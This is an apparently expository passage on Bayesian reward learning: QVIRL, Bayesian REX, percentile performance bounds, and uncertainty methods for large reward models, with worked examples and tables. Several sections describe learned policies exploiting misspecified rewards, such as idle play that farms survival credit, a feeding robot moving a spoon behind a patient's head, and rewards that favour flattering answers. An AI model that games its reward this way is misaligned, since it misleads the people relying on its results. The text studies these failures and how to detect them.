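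Bajgar and colleagues found this sensitivity in a nine-state grid with a prior standard deviation of 66. With λ at 0.1, AVRIL's posterior was almost the same as the prior. At 0.2, the posterior standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, compared with 40 to 64 in the reference samples. At 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight states. A designer without reference samples would have no obvious way to choose among these settings.

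### A joint distribution over the action values

QVIRL, the 2026 method from Bajgar and colleagues, also uses variational inference but keeps a distribution over action values. A neural network takes a state and an action and outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a short list of numbers called an embedding. State-action pairs with similar embeddings have strongly correlated action values. For any set of pairs, these outputs define a joint Gaussian distribution over their action values, and the Bellman equation turns it into a distribution over rewards.

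The correlations matter a great deal. Suppose an action's value and the value of the next state each have a standard deviation of 10, because the data don't fix the overall level. With γ = 0.9 and a correlation of 0.99, the variance of the reward is

10² − 2 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 10 × 10 + 0.9² × 10² = 2.8,

which is a standard deviation of about 1.7. If the learner ignored the correlation, the standard deviation would be 13.5. It would then report eight times too much uncertainty about the reward.

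Two parts of the calculation have no exact solution. The first is the maximum over actions in the Bellman equation, because the larger of two Gaussian quantities doesn't have a Gaussian distribution. QVIRL uses a method Charles Clark published in 1961. The method calculates the exact mean and variance of the larger of two action values, treats the result as Gaussian, compares it with the next action value, and continues until it has covered every action.

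A simpler option is to use only the distribution of the action with the highest mean. For two independent action values, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected maximum is 0.56. The simpler option gives 0, so with γ = 0.9 the calculated reward would be 0.51 too high. If one action's mean is higher by 3, the error in the expected maximum is only about 0.009. The error is therefore largest where it is unclear which action is best. Bajgar and colleagues found that the simpler option worked well in most cases, and they recommend it as a starting point for anyone writing their own version.

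The second difficulty is the likelihood. The probability of an observed action is now the average of the Boltzmann formula over all plausible action values, and this average has no known closed form. QVIRL adapts an approximation from Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*:

P(a | s) ≈ 1 / Σ exp(−β(μ_a − μ_a′) / √(1 + 3β²v / π²)),

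where the sum runs over every action a′, μ is the mean of an action value, and v is the variance of the difference between the values of a and a′. More uncertainty about the difference moves the probabilities closer together. In the slow lane, changing is worth 0.8 more than keeping, so with β = 1 a learner that was sure of this would give changing a probability of 0.69. If the difference had a standard deviation of 2, the probability would fall to about 0.63.

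*Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) shows where approximations of this type introduce error. The Boltzmann probability of an action combines its pairwise comparisons with all the alternatives. The approximation first averages each comparison separately before combining them, and later approximates each of those averages. Bajgar and colleagues compared their formula with 10,000 random samples and judged it reasonably good, although it became less accurate as the correlation between action values fell. They tested only two actions, which require a single comparison, so the first step was exact. Their test therefore doesn't measure the error that the first step introduces with more actions.

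QVIRL's training objective also differs from that of standard variational inference, which averages the logarithm of the likelihood. QVIRL averages the probability of each action first and then takes the logarithm. Suppose half of the distribution gives an observed action a probability of 0.9 and the other half gives it 0.1. The standard objective scores this as −1.20 and QVIRL scores it as −0.69. QVIRL therefore penalizes including reward functions that explain the data badly less than the standard objective does. This is another way in which its posterior is approximate, so it needs testing against a reference.

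### Comparing the fitted posteriors with samples

Bajgar and colleagues created 100 random 8 × 8 grids and gave each learner five demonstrations of up to five steps. They used 5,000 ValueWalk samples per grid as the reference for the true posterior. They favored AVRIL by using a version that knows the grid's transition probabilities and by tuning λ on ten separate grids to minimize the distance from the reference.

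| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probability inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Distance of the reward posterior from ValueWalk's | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance of the predicted policy from ValueWalk's | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

AVRIL's intervals missed the true reward almost half the time, which fits the explanation above. QVIRL's intervals were about as reliable as ValueWalk's. Good coverage alone is weak evidence, however, because if the prior is correct, a learner that ignored the demonstrations and reported the prior would also produce intervals that contain the true reward about 90% of the time. The distance between reward posteriors is more informative, and QVIRL was much closer to the reference on that measure. Its advantage was smaller for the predicted policy, where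 a distance of 0 means identical action probabilities and 1 means completely different ones.

The test conditions were also favourable, because the learners used the same prior that had generated the rewards and the same β that had generated the demonstrations. In a separate experiment with a wrong β, QVIRL generally did better when β was set slightly below the expert's actual rationality than when it was set above it. With very few demonstrations, a β below the true value worked best. This may be because, as in the toll example, a β that is too high makes the learner draw overconfident conclusions from a handful of choices.

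The team then trained a policy from each posterior, in one version to maximise the average return and in the other to maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average return over the worst 10% of reward functions in the posterior. The returns below are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100. The last column measures every policy against ValueWalk's posterior.

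| Policy | Return under the true reward | Return in the worst 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average | −22.2 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 14.0 |

QVIRL's average-return policy was only a few points behind ValueWalk's under the true reward, but about 11 points behind in the worst cases. Optimising QVIRL's own CVaR raised the worst-case result by only 0.7, with standard errors around 3, and lowered the return under the true reward by about 4. Bajgar and colleagues take this as a sign that QVIRL represents the tail of the posterior less accurately than the mean. A Gaussian is symmetric, while some of the sampled reward posteriors have a longer negative tail. This is a significant weakness for a designer who wants to use the posterior to guard against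 bad outcomes.

The best policy for the true reward scored −4.1 in the last column, below every policy in the table except AVRIL's first. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares, and this policy freely crossed squares outside that set. A policy that is cautious given the evidence can therefore be quite different from the one the person would want.

### From grids to video games

QVIRL took 2 to 15 minutes on a single processor core for every task except the video games. On a spacecraft-landing task and a highway-driving task, it matched the expert with fewer demonstrations than the other methods and varied less between runs. The advantage shrank with more demonstrations, and every method reached expert level with 15 demonstrations of landing or 3 of driving.

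The largest test used two Atari games, with screen pixels as input and 20 demonstrations of each game. Training took about 90 minutes for Pong and about 7 hours for Space Invaders on an older data-centre GPU. The comparison included behavioural cloning, which learns to copy the expert's actions without inferring a reward.

| Method | Pong score | Space Invaders score | Log-probability of expert's actions, Pong | Log-probability of expert's actions, Space Invaders |
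|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | 597 | −14.81 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 | −12.43 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 | −8.79 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 | −2.09 | −5.19 |

QVIRL's scores were close to those of IQ-Learn, which keeps only a point estimate. The posterior therefore didn't improve performance on these games, but it didn't reduce it much either. It did help QVIRL predict expert actions that the learners had not seen. The other methods often gave these actions almost no probability.

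Even so, QVIRL's predictions were not well calibrated on these games. Both games normally have six actions, so if the log-probabilities are averages per action, uniform guessing would score −1.79, better than QVIRL on either game. No reference posterior exists for problems of this size, so the evidence that QVIRL's reward intervals are reliable comes from the grids.

The larger problems also required the designers to make more choices. Bayes' rule fixes the balance between the data and the prior in the grids, but in continuous environments QVIRL trains on small batches and needs a coefficient to set that balance. The coefficient affects the width of the posterior. For the Atari games, the prior measured similarity between screens by comparing image patches, movement between frames and overall layout, and the team chose the weights separately for each game.

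The group that developed both ValueWalk and QVIRL ran all of these comparisons with AVRIL, and none of them covers the medical setting that AVRIL was built for. QVIRL learns its posterior only at the states in its training data. If that data comes only from demonstrations, nothing in the objective keeps the posterior close to the prior elsewhere, and the reported uncertainty depends on how the network extrapolates. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend adding other transitions, for example from the partly trained policy acting in a simulator. Hospitals can't let a partly trained policy treat patients to collect this data, so in medicine the extra transitions would have to come from existing records or a model of how patients respond to treatment.

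## Using comparisons and learned features to make sampling cheap

ValueWalk and QVIRL avoid planning by starting from action values. A learner can also avoid it by using a different kind of data. A demonstration shows only what the person chose, so its likelihood needs planning to find the values of the rejected actions. A comparison between two recorded trajectories already contains both options and everything that followed. The learner only has to add up a candidate's rewards along each recording:

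R(τ) = the sum of r(s) over every state s in trajectory τ.

The likelihood is then the Bradley–Terry model, multiplied over all the comparisons:

P(D | r) = Π σ(β(R(preferred trajectory) − R(other trajectory))).

Bayesian learning from trajectory comparisons needs no Q-values, simulator or model of the environment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces the approach back to at least 2014. Early methods mostly used a few hand-designed features. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to video games with screen pixels as input, using a method called Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX).

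Comparisons take less computation than demonstrations but provide different information. Brown and colleagues compared the two on 100 random 6 × 6 grids, which were small enough for ordinary Bayesian IRL to solve every planning problem. The table gives the average policy loss, which is the best possible return minus the learned policy's return.

| Method and data | 2 trajectories | 5 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
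| Bayesian IRL, optimal demonstrations | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian REX, ranked random trajectories | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian REX, optimal demonstrations ranked above random ones | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 |
| Bayesian IRL, random trajectories treated as demonstrations | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.158 |

An optimal demonstration gives information about every action the expert did not choose, while two ranked trajectories give only one comparison. But with ten or more trajectories, rankings of random behaviour were as useful as expert demonstrations. When the expert was good and there were no rankings, planning got more information from the same data.

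### Frozen features and stored sums

Even without planning, sampling takes a lot of computation when the reward function is a deep network. If each of 12 recordings has 2,000 frames, scoring one proposal takes 24,000 passes through the network. Bayesian REX reduces this computation in five steps.

1. Train a network that turns each game state (four consecutive greyscale frames) into 64 numbers, the features φ(s).
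2. Freeze the network.
3. Define the reward as a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = w·φ(s), with the weights w scaled to length one.
4. Add up the features over every frame of each recording, and store the total Φ(τ).
5. Run Metropolis–Hastings on the weights alone.

The fourth step works because the reward is linear in the features. The return of a recording is the sum of w·φ(s) over its frames, which equals w·Φ(τ), so the learner doesn't need to process the frames again.

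Suppose someone ranks three recordings of a car joining a motorway, and the network has learned two features, distance covered and time spent too close to another car.

| Recording | Total distance | Total time too close | Return if w = (0.6, −0.8) | Return if w = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ranked first | 8 | 1 | 4.0 | 8 |
| B, ranked second | 10 | 4 | 2.8 | 10 |
| C, ranked third | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 3 |

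With β = 1, the first candidate gives the three comparisons (A over B, B over C, A over C) probabilities of 0.77, 0.73 and 0.90, for a likelihood of 0.51. The second candidate puts weight only on distance and ranks B above A, so its likelihood is 0.12. Under a flat prior, a walk at the first candidate would accept a move to the second with probability 0.23. Scoring each candidate took six multiplications, regardless of how long the recordings were.

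With 12 recordings and 64 features, each proposal takes 768 multiplications. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop without using its graphics processor, or about 3 milliseconds per sample. They estimate that a single sample from ordinary Bayesian IRL would take more than 10 hours of reinforcement learning on these games.

The samples are still correlated. In most of the games, the walk changed each weight by about 0.005 per proposal, while a typical weight in a 64-number vector of length one is 0.125. Moving a weight by that much takes at least (0.125/0.005)² = 625 proposals. For a weight that the comparisons leave undetermined, a run of 200,000 proposals is equivalent to at most a few hundred independent samples. Each proposal takes 3 milliseconds, so running the walk ten times longer is easy.

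### Where the features come from

The network learns its features from the recordings by training on five tasks at once, four of which need no human labels. In the first, it predicts which action the player took between two consecutive states, which helps the features capture what the player controls. In the other three, it predicts the features of the state that follows an action, estimates how many steps separate two states, and reconstructs the screen. In the fifth task, it predicts which of two short clips comes from the higher-ranked recording.

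The fifth task was essential in some games. Without it, the final agents scored 0 in the racing game Enduro and under 200 in the shooting game Beam Rider, far below the recordings they had learned from. With this task included, the same rankings first shape the features and then supply the likelihood. The posterior treats the features as known in advance, so it partly counts the evidence twice.

A ranking of 12 recordings also produces 66 pairs, and the likelihood multiplies them as if they were 66 separate judgements. If a person ranks the best recording last by mistake, all 11 pairs that include it are wrong. Both effects tend to make the posterior narrower than the evidence justifies. Its width also depends on the scale of the features, which has the same effect as β. Brown and colleagues set β to 1 in these experiments, so the network's training in effect determines how reliable the person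 is assumed to be.

### Five Atari games

Brown and colleagues tested the method on 12 recordings for each of five games. Partly trained reinforcement learning agents played the games, and the rankings came from the true game score, so the rankings contained no human mistakes. The learner had no access to the score or the number of lives. The team trained one agent on the posterior mean reward and another on the most probable reward. They compared both with T-REX, an earlier method that fits a single reward network to the same rankings. Each score is an average over 30 plays.

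| Game | Best recording | Posterior mean | Most probable reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

Every agent beat the best recording, and the posterior mean beat T-REX in three of the five games. GAIL, a method that copies the demonstrator's behaviour, scored below the best recording in every game. Keeping a posterior therefore didn't require giving up performance. The gains over T-REX may come as much from the extra training tasks as from the posterior, since T-REX had neither. The clearest evidence for using the whole distribution is Enduro, where the agent trained on the mean reward scored more than three times as high as the one trained on the most probable reward.

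### Judging a policy by a low percentile

A posterior can also show how badly a given policy might perform. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a way to do this with ordinary Bayesian IRL. For each sampled reward function, they calculate the loss

best possible return under r − return of the policy under r.

The method sorts the losses and takes a high percentile, such as the 95th. To allow for sampling error, it reports a slightly larger loss from the sorted list. With 1,000 samples, the 95th percentile is the 950th smallest loss, and reporting the 961st gives 95% confidence of not underestimating the true percentile. This assumes independent samples, so correlated samples need a larger margin.

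On 200 random 9 × 9 grids, the 95th-percentile bound was at least as large as the true loss 98% of the time. An earlier theoretical guarantee would have required 23,146 demonstrations to match the bound that Brown and Niekum got from one. But the bound depended heavily on β. When 20% of the demonstrator's actions were random and β was 50, the bound often underestimated the loss, while β values above 1 and up to 10 worked well.

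In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum had the learner rank three policies using one collision-free demonstration of 100 steps. The percentile bounds were 0.85 for a policy that avoided other cars, 1.09 for one that ignored them and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A cruder bound, based on the worst reward function that the features allow, ranked the safe driver last. The safe driver preferred the right-hand lane and the demonstrator didn't, and the cruder bound penalised this difference without accounting for how unlikely a person would be to care so much about lanes.

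*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses bounds of this kind to decide when a robot has seen enough demonstrations. On a 5 × 5 grid, the bounds came close to zero within five or six demonstrations. The method's main drawback, according to Brown and Niekum, is that it must plan repeatedly, both to draw the samples and to find the best possible return under each one.

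Bayesian REX avoids both uses of planning. To evaluate a policy π, it runs the policy 100 times, averages the feature totals to get Φ(π), and computes the return w·Φ(π) for every sampled w. The 5th percentile of these returns is a lower bound that should hold with 95% probability if the posterior is right. The bound is on the policy's return rather than its loss relative to the best policy, because finding the best policy for each sampled w would require planning. A bound of 30 therefore means little on its own and is useful mainly for comparing policies.

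### Policies that exploit the learned reward

Brown and colleagues used these percentiles to compare policies A to D, four stages of an agent that was learning from the true score. They also tested an idle policy that never acts. Better players usually survive longer, so a learned reward can give a little credit for every frame. In some games, an idle player survives until the emulator stops after about 100,000 frames, so it can collect a large total without playing. The table compares the idle policy with D, the best of the four.

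| Game and policy | True score | Frames | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, D | 2,587 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider, idle | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Seaquest, D | 888 | 2,265 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest, idle | 0 | 99,994 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |
| Breakout, D | 41 | 1,021 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout, idle | 0 | 7,000 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Breakout, trained on most probable reward | 401 | 8,780 | 98.2 | −370.2 |

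In Beam Rider, the idle policy looked good by its mean return but bad by its 5th-percentile return. Divided by the number of frames, the mean was about 0.001 per frame and the 5th percentile about −0.016. Some sampled reward functions made doing nothing slightly good and others made it slightly bad, and these small differences added up over 100,000 frames.

In Seaquest, the corresponding figures were 0.025 and 0.008. Nearly all the samples gave idling a positive reward, so the idle policy's 5th percentile was far above that of every real player. A low percentile can reveal an exploit only if some samples penalise it. Adding one ranked recording of 3,000 idle steps lowered the idle policy's 5th percentile to −578.2, well below the others.

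Breakout shows the opposite error. The policy with the lowest percentile scored 401, ten times as much as D. The best recording had scored only 32, and Brown and colleagues suggest that the rankings couldn't rule out a reward for hitting only the lower bricks. The low percentile was a reasonable warning given the evidence, but choosing by it would have meant rejecting the best policy. After the team added one recording from this policy, ranked best, and one from the idle policy, ranked worst, the two policies' percentiles became 289.1 and −13.5, respectively. In Enduro and Space Invaders, the idle policy also had the lowest mean, so the percentile wasn't needed to detect it.

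One of the researchers also recorded deliberately odd play. In Beam Rider, the percentiles correctly ranked four players, who played well, played badly, only pretended to shoot at enemies, and flew into enemy fire. In Space Invaders, a player who hid behind a shelter and scored nothing got a higher percentile (39.0) than one who scored 315 points (25.9), because hiding made the game last longer. The percentiles ranked the players correctly when the comparison covered only the first 600 steps.

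A policy trained on the learned reward has a further advantage in such comparisons, because training looks for whatever that reward overvalues. Over 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, a policy trained with Bayesian REX had a 5th percentile of 38.1 and a true score of 649. A policy trained on the real score had a percentile of 19.5 and a true score of 2,135. (How to train a policy against the low percentiles themselves is a matter for the section on choosing actions.)

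### What the frozen features leave out

Brown and colleagues state that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the random walk explores the posterior quickly and the rankings are accurate. The features are the hardest of these to check. Once the network is frozen, any reward function that isn't a weighted sum of its 64 outputs has a prior probability of zero. If the network gives two situations the same features, every sample gives them the same reward, so the posterior has no uncertainty about whether their rewards differ.

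The Seaquest result may be partly an error of this kind. Brown and colleagues also trained an ensemble of five T-REX networks, each with its own features. Its average prediction put the idle policy far below all the real players. But in Beam Rider, Breakout and Seaquest, the ensemble's 5th percentile was lower for D than for A, the weakest of the four, so it was a poor guide to ordinary play. The networks were also trained without the four label-free tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the features.

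In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He, Brown and colleagues (2022) studied how reward networks can learn the wrong features from comparisons. They trained reward networks on three simulated robot tasks, using 52,326 comparisons per task, and then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
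|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward rated the worse policy higher, so the failure wasn't due to poor training of the policy. In the feeding task, the spoon approached from in front of the face in nearly all the recordings. The network learned to reduce the signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions instead of the distance, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The number of comparisons also overstates the amount of data, because the comparisons are all the possible pairs from 324 trajectories.

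These networks were point estimates, so the experiments don't test whether a posterior would have helped. The feeding task suggests that this depends on which features the learner has. Suppose φ₁ is the signed difference and φ₂ is the distance. In front of the face they are equal, so the recordings determine only the sum of their weights. If the learner has both features, the posterior keeps the prior's uncertainty about how that sum is divided. Some samples penalise the space behind the head and others reward it, so a low percentile of reward across the samples would flag the robot's plan. If the frozen network has kept only φ₁, every sample that rewards approaching the mouth also rewards going past it.

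Giving the network all the relevant inputs doesn't ensure that it learns the right feature. In the scratching task, the network had the tool's position and force at the current and previous steps, which is enough to tell whether the robot has scratched. More data and a larger network still didn't produce a successful policy. Performance improved sharply only when Tien and colleagues added an input that directly indicated a successful scratch. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a person taught the robot a missing feature before it learned the reward. The resulting rewards were more accurate than those from learning everything from demonstrations at once.

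The dependence on rankings is easier to foresee. When no one supplies them, a program can generate them by adding random noise to a copied policy and assuming that more noise means worse behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) constructs a dataset for which every reward function that maximises the ranking likelihood is badly suboptimal, and shows that the problem also affects automatic rankings. This is a worst-case result about the best fit, not the posterior, and it doesn't show how often such datasets occur.

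Robotics researchers still use the same basic design. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) learns features from how people explore a robot's behaviours, then updates a posterior over the weights of a linear reward after each choice. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) learns the features and weights together from comparisons, so the features can still change as people answer. This corrects some bad features, but the stored sums can no longer be reused, because any change to the network changes all of them.

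## Approximating the posterior for large neural reward models

Bayesian REX samples 64 weights, but the reward models used to train language models have billions. To build one, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The rest of the network, called the backbone, turns a prompt x and an answer y into a list of numbers called an embedding, z, which the new last layer turns into a reward.

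Even a Gaussian posterior over all of these weights would be far too large to store, because it needs a covariance matrix, which records how uncertain each weight is and how its error correlates with every other weight's. For 7 billion weights, the matrix has about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries and takes nearly 200 million terabytes at four bytes each. For a last layer with 4,096 weights, it has 16.8 million entries and takes 67 megabytes. A random walk over all the weights would avoid the matrix, but each proposal would require scoring every answer in the dataset again. The public dataset UltraFeedback has about 62,000 comparisons of two answers each, so one proposal would take 124,000 passes through the network.

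Practical methods either let only a small part of the network vary or keep a handful of different versions of it. *RewardUQ* puts them in a common form, in which each method gives an answer a reward r(x, y) and an uncertainty u(x, y). The interval for the reward is then

r(x, y) ± c × u(x, y).

The designer chooses c. *RewardUQ* set c to 2 for some methods and 0.5 for another, so two methods can give the same u even when their uncertainty differs.

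### Ensembles of models, heads and adapters

The most common method is an ensemble, in which developers train several reward models separately on the same comparisons. The models differ in the random starting values of their last layers and in the order of the data. Some teams also give each model its own random resample of the comparisons. With K models, the reward and uncertainty are the mean and standard deviation of their scores:

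r = (1/K) Σ r_k,  u = √( Σ (r_k − r)² / (K − 1) ).

If five reward models score an answer 2.1, 1.8, 2.4, 2.0 and 2.2, the estimated reward is their mean, 2.1, and the uncertainty is their sample standard deviation, 0.22. If they score another answer 4.0, −1.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 1.5, the estimated reward is again 2.1, but the uncertainty is 1.98.

A full ensemble trains every weight of every model, so five models take five times as much training and storage as one, and scoring an answer takes five forward passes.

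*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods for fine-tuned models, describes an ensemble as, in principle, a set of samples from the true posterior. But training looks for the best fit, while a posterior sample can be any candidate that fits reasonably well. Suppose each member trains only a linear last layer on the same frozen embeddings, with a penalty on large weights. This problem has a single best solution, so every member would reach it and they would not disagree at all, even after only three comparisons. In larger networks, different starting points lead to different solutions, but nothing ensures that their spread matches the posterior's. Members can also share a mistake. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that ensembles still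 exploit a misleading feature when all members agree on it.

An ensemble of heads takes much less compute. Developers freeze the backbone and train several small networks, called heads, that each turn the embedding into a reward. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads with two layers of 128 units each. With an embedding of 4,096 numbers, each head has about 540,000 weights. The backbone runs once per answer, and the heads add very little compute.

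To keep the heads different from one another, *RewardUQ* adds a penalty to each head's training loss:

(λ/d) × |θ_k − θ_k,start|²,

where θ_k holds the head's d weights and θ_k,start holds their random starting values. If the comparisons never test some property of an answer, nothing in the data pulls the relevant weights away from where they began, and the heads keep disagreeing about it. The starting values thus act somewhat like draws from a prior. As with Bayesian REX, the frozen embedding limits what the heads can express.

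Low-rank adapters (LoRA) extend the uncertainty to the backbone with moderate compute and memory. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, B and A together have 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. *BLoB* (2024) puts the typical reduction in trainable weights at about three orders of magnitude. Adapters also reduce training memory, because the usual training algorithm stores two running averages for every weight it changes, which triples the memory for those weights (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023).

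*RewardUQ* trains eight adapters, each with its own linear last layer. The adapters take little space, but each one changes the computation inside the backbone, so scoring an answer takes eight passes through it. *RewardUQ* therefore tested adapter ensembles only on models with up to 4 billion weights, but tested ensembles of heads on models with up to 32 billion.

Adapter ensembles may be worth the extra passes. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) report in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* that, in earlier work, adapter ensembles helped about as much as full ensembles when choosing the best of several answers, while ensembles of last layers helped only a little. They also cite criticism that the members of ordinary adapter ensembles are too alike, which led another group to add a penalty that keeps them different.

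### Dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share p of the numbers in a layer to zero at each step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Monte Carlo dropout also does this when the model scores answers. The developer scores each answer K times with different random zeros and takes the mean and standard deviation of the scores, as with an ensemble. This requires only one trained model and no extra weights. If the zeros apply only to the embedding, the backbone can run once and only the last layer runs K times.

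The version in *RewardUQ* has no separate reward layer. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons directly. The reward comes from how much training has changed the probability of an answer:

r(x, y) = λ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on x,

where π is the trained model and π_ref is the model before training. If λ is 0.1 and training has tripled an answer's probability, the first term is 0.11. The second term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in comparisons. *RewardUQ* applies 20 sets of random zeros just before the layer that predicts words.

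Samplawski and colleagues note that dropout has an interpretation as approximate variational inference, but a simple case shows how far its uncertainty can be from a posterior's. If the reward is a weighted sum of the embedding and the surviving numbers are scaled up to keep the average unchanged, the variance is

u² = p / (1 − p) × Σ θᵢ² zᵢ².

The number of comparisons doesn't appear in this formula. If 100 and 100,000 comparisons led to the same weights, dropout would give the same uncertainty for both. If the data never tested a feature and its weight stayed at zero, the feature would add no uncertainty, even though the learner has no evidence about it.

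### The Laplace approximation on the last layer

The Laplace approximation starts from a single trained model and measures how quickly the comparisons become less likely as the weights move away from their best values. The faster this happens, the more precisely the data determine the weights and the narrower the posterior.

Applied to a linear last layer, the method freezes the backbone and treats the layer's weights θ as uncertain, with a Gaussian prior of variance 1/λ on each. For every comparison, let d be the preferred answer's embedding minus the other answer's. The developer first finds the most probable weights, θ*, by minimising

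−Σ log σ(θ·d) + (λ/2) |θ|².

The second step is to compute the Hessian, a matrix that measures the curvature of this function at θ*:

H = Σ w d dᵀ + λI, with w = p(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the trained model gives to the observed preference. The approximate posterior is a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹. For an answer with embedding z, this gives

r = θ*·z,  u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z).

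Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for how complete an answer is and one for how much it flatters the user. A person compares three pairs of answers, preferring the more complete answer in two pairs and the less complete one in the third. Flattery differs in only one pair, and only slightly. With λ = 0.25, each weight has a prior standard deviation of 2, and the most probable weights are about 0.57 for completeness and 0.59 for flattery.

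| Comparison | Difference in completeness | Difference in flattery | p | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.184 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.208 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.231 |

The entry of H for completeness is 0.184 × 2² + 0.208 × 1² + 0.231 × (−1)² + 0.25 = 1.42. The entry for flattery is 0.208 × 0.5² + 0.25 = 0.30, and the entry that links the two is 0.208 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.10. Written row by row, the matrix and its inverse are

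H = [1.42, 0.10; 0.10, 0.30],  H⁻¹ = [0.72, −0.25; −0.25, 3.40].

Now take two new answers. One is complete without flattery, with embedding (2, 0), and the other is pure flattery, with embedding (0, 2).

| Answer | Reward | Uncertainty before the comparisons | Uncertainty after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, (2, 0) | 1.14 | 4 | 1.70 |
| Flattering, (0, 2) | 1.18 | 4 | 3.69 |

A learner using a point estimate would choose the flattering answer by a small margin. The Laplace approximation shows that the learner has learned a fair amount about completeness from the comparisons and almost nothing about flattery. Dropout with p = 0.1 on the same weights would give uncertainties of 0.38 and 0.39, which don't reflect this difference.

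As in Bayesian REX, the reward is a weighted sum of frozen features, but a single matrix replaces the random walk. After one pass through the data to collect the embeddings, computing the uncertainty of an answer takes about 17 million multiplications for a 4,096-number embedding, whereas a 7-billion-weight backbone needs roughly 7 billion for every word it processes. The method relies on the posterior having a single, roughly Gaussian peak. With a linear last layer, the function above has only one minimum, so the posterior has only one peak, though it can still be lopsided when there are few comparisons.

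Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, chose this method for a learner that keeps collecting new comparisons. They avoid the Hessian of the whole network because computing it takes a full pass over a growing dataset, its size grows with the square of the number of weights, and it may have negative curvature in some directions, which no Gaussian can match. The last layer of their language model has only about 512 weights, so they can compute its Hessian exactly.

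### Constant offsets and missing weights

The constant offset that comparisons leave open can inflate the disagreement within an ensemble. *RewardUQ* addresses this by adding another penalty to the training loss for each pair of answers:

γ × (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the other one. Rewards of 5 and 4 give a penalty of 81γ, while rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 give none and predict the same preference. *RewardUQ* calls this centring crucial and often overlooked, although its own search for the best settings left the penalty out for some base models.

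The same problem can affect the Laplace approximation. Suppose the embedding in the example has a third number that equals 1 for every answer. This number cancels in every difference d, so the variance of its weight stays at the prior value of 4. The uncertainties of the two answers rise from 1.70 and 3.69 to 2.62 and 4.19, although the uncertainty about which answer is better is unchanged. A developer can avoid this by replacing z with z − z′ to compute the uncertainty of the reward difference. For the complete answer and the flattering one, the result is 4.3 with or without the third number.

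The weights w in the Hessian depend on θ*, which changes whenever the model learns from a new comparison, so the developer would have to recompute the entire sum each time. For 62,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, that takes about 10¹² multiplications. Like earlier work, *RewardUQ* avoids this by setting all the weights to 1. A new comparison then adds a single term d dᵀ to H, and a standard formula updates H⁻¹ without inverting the matrix again.

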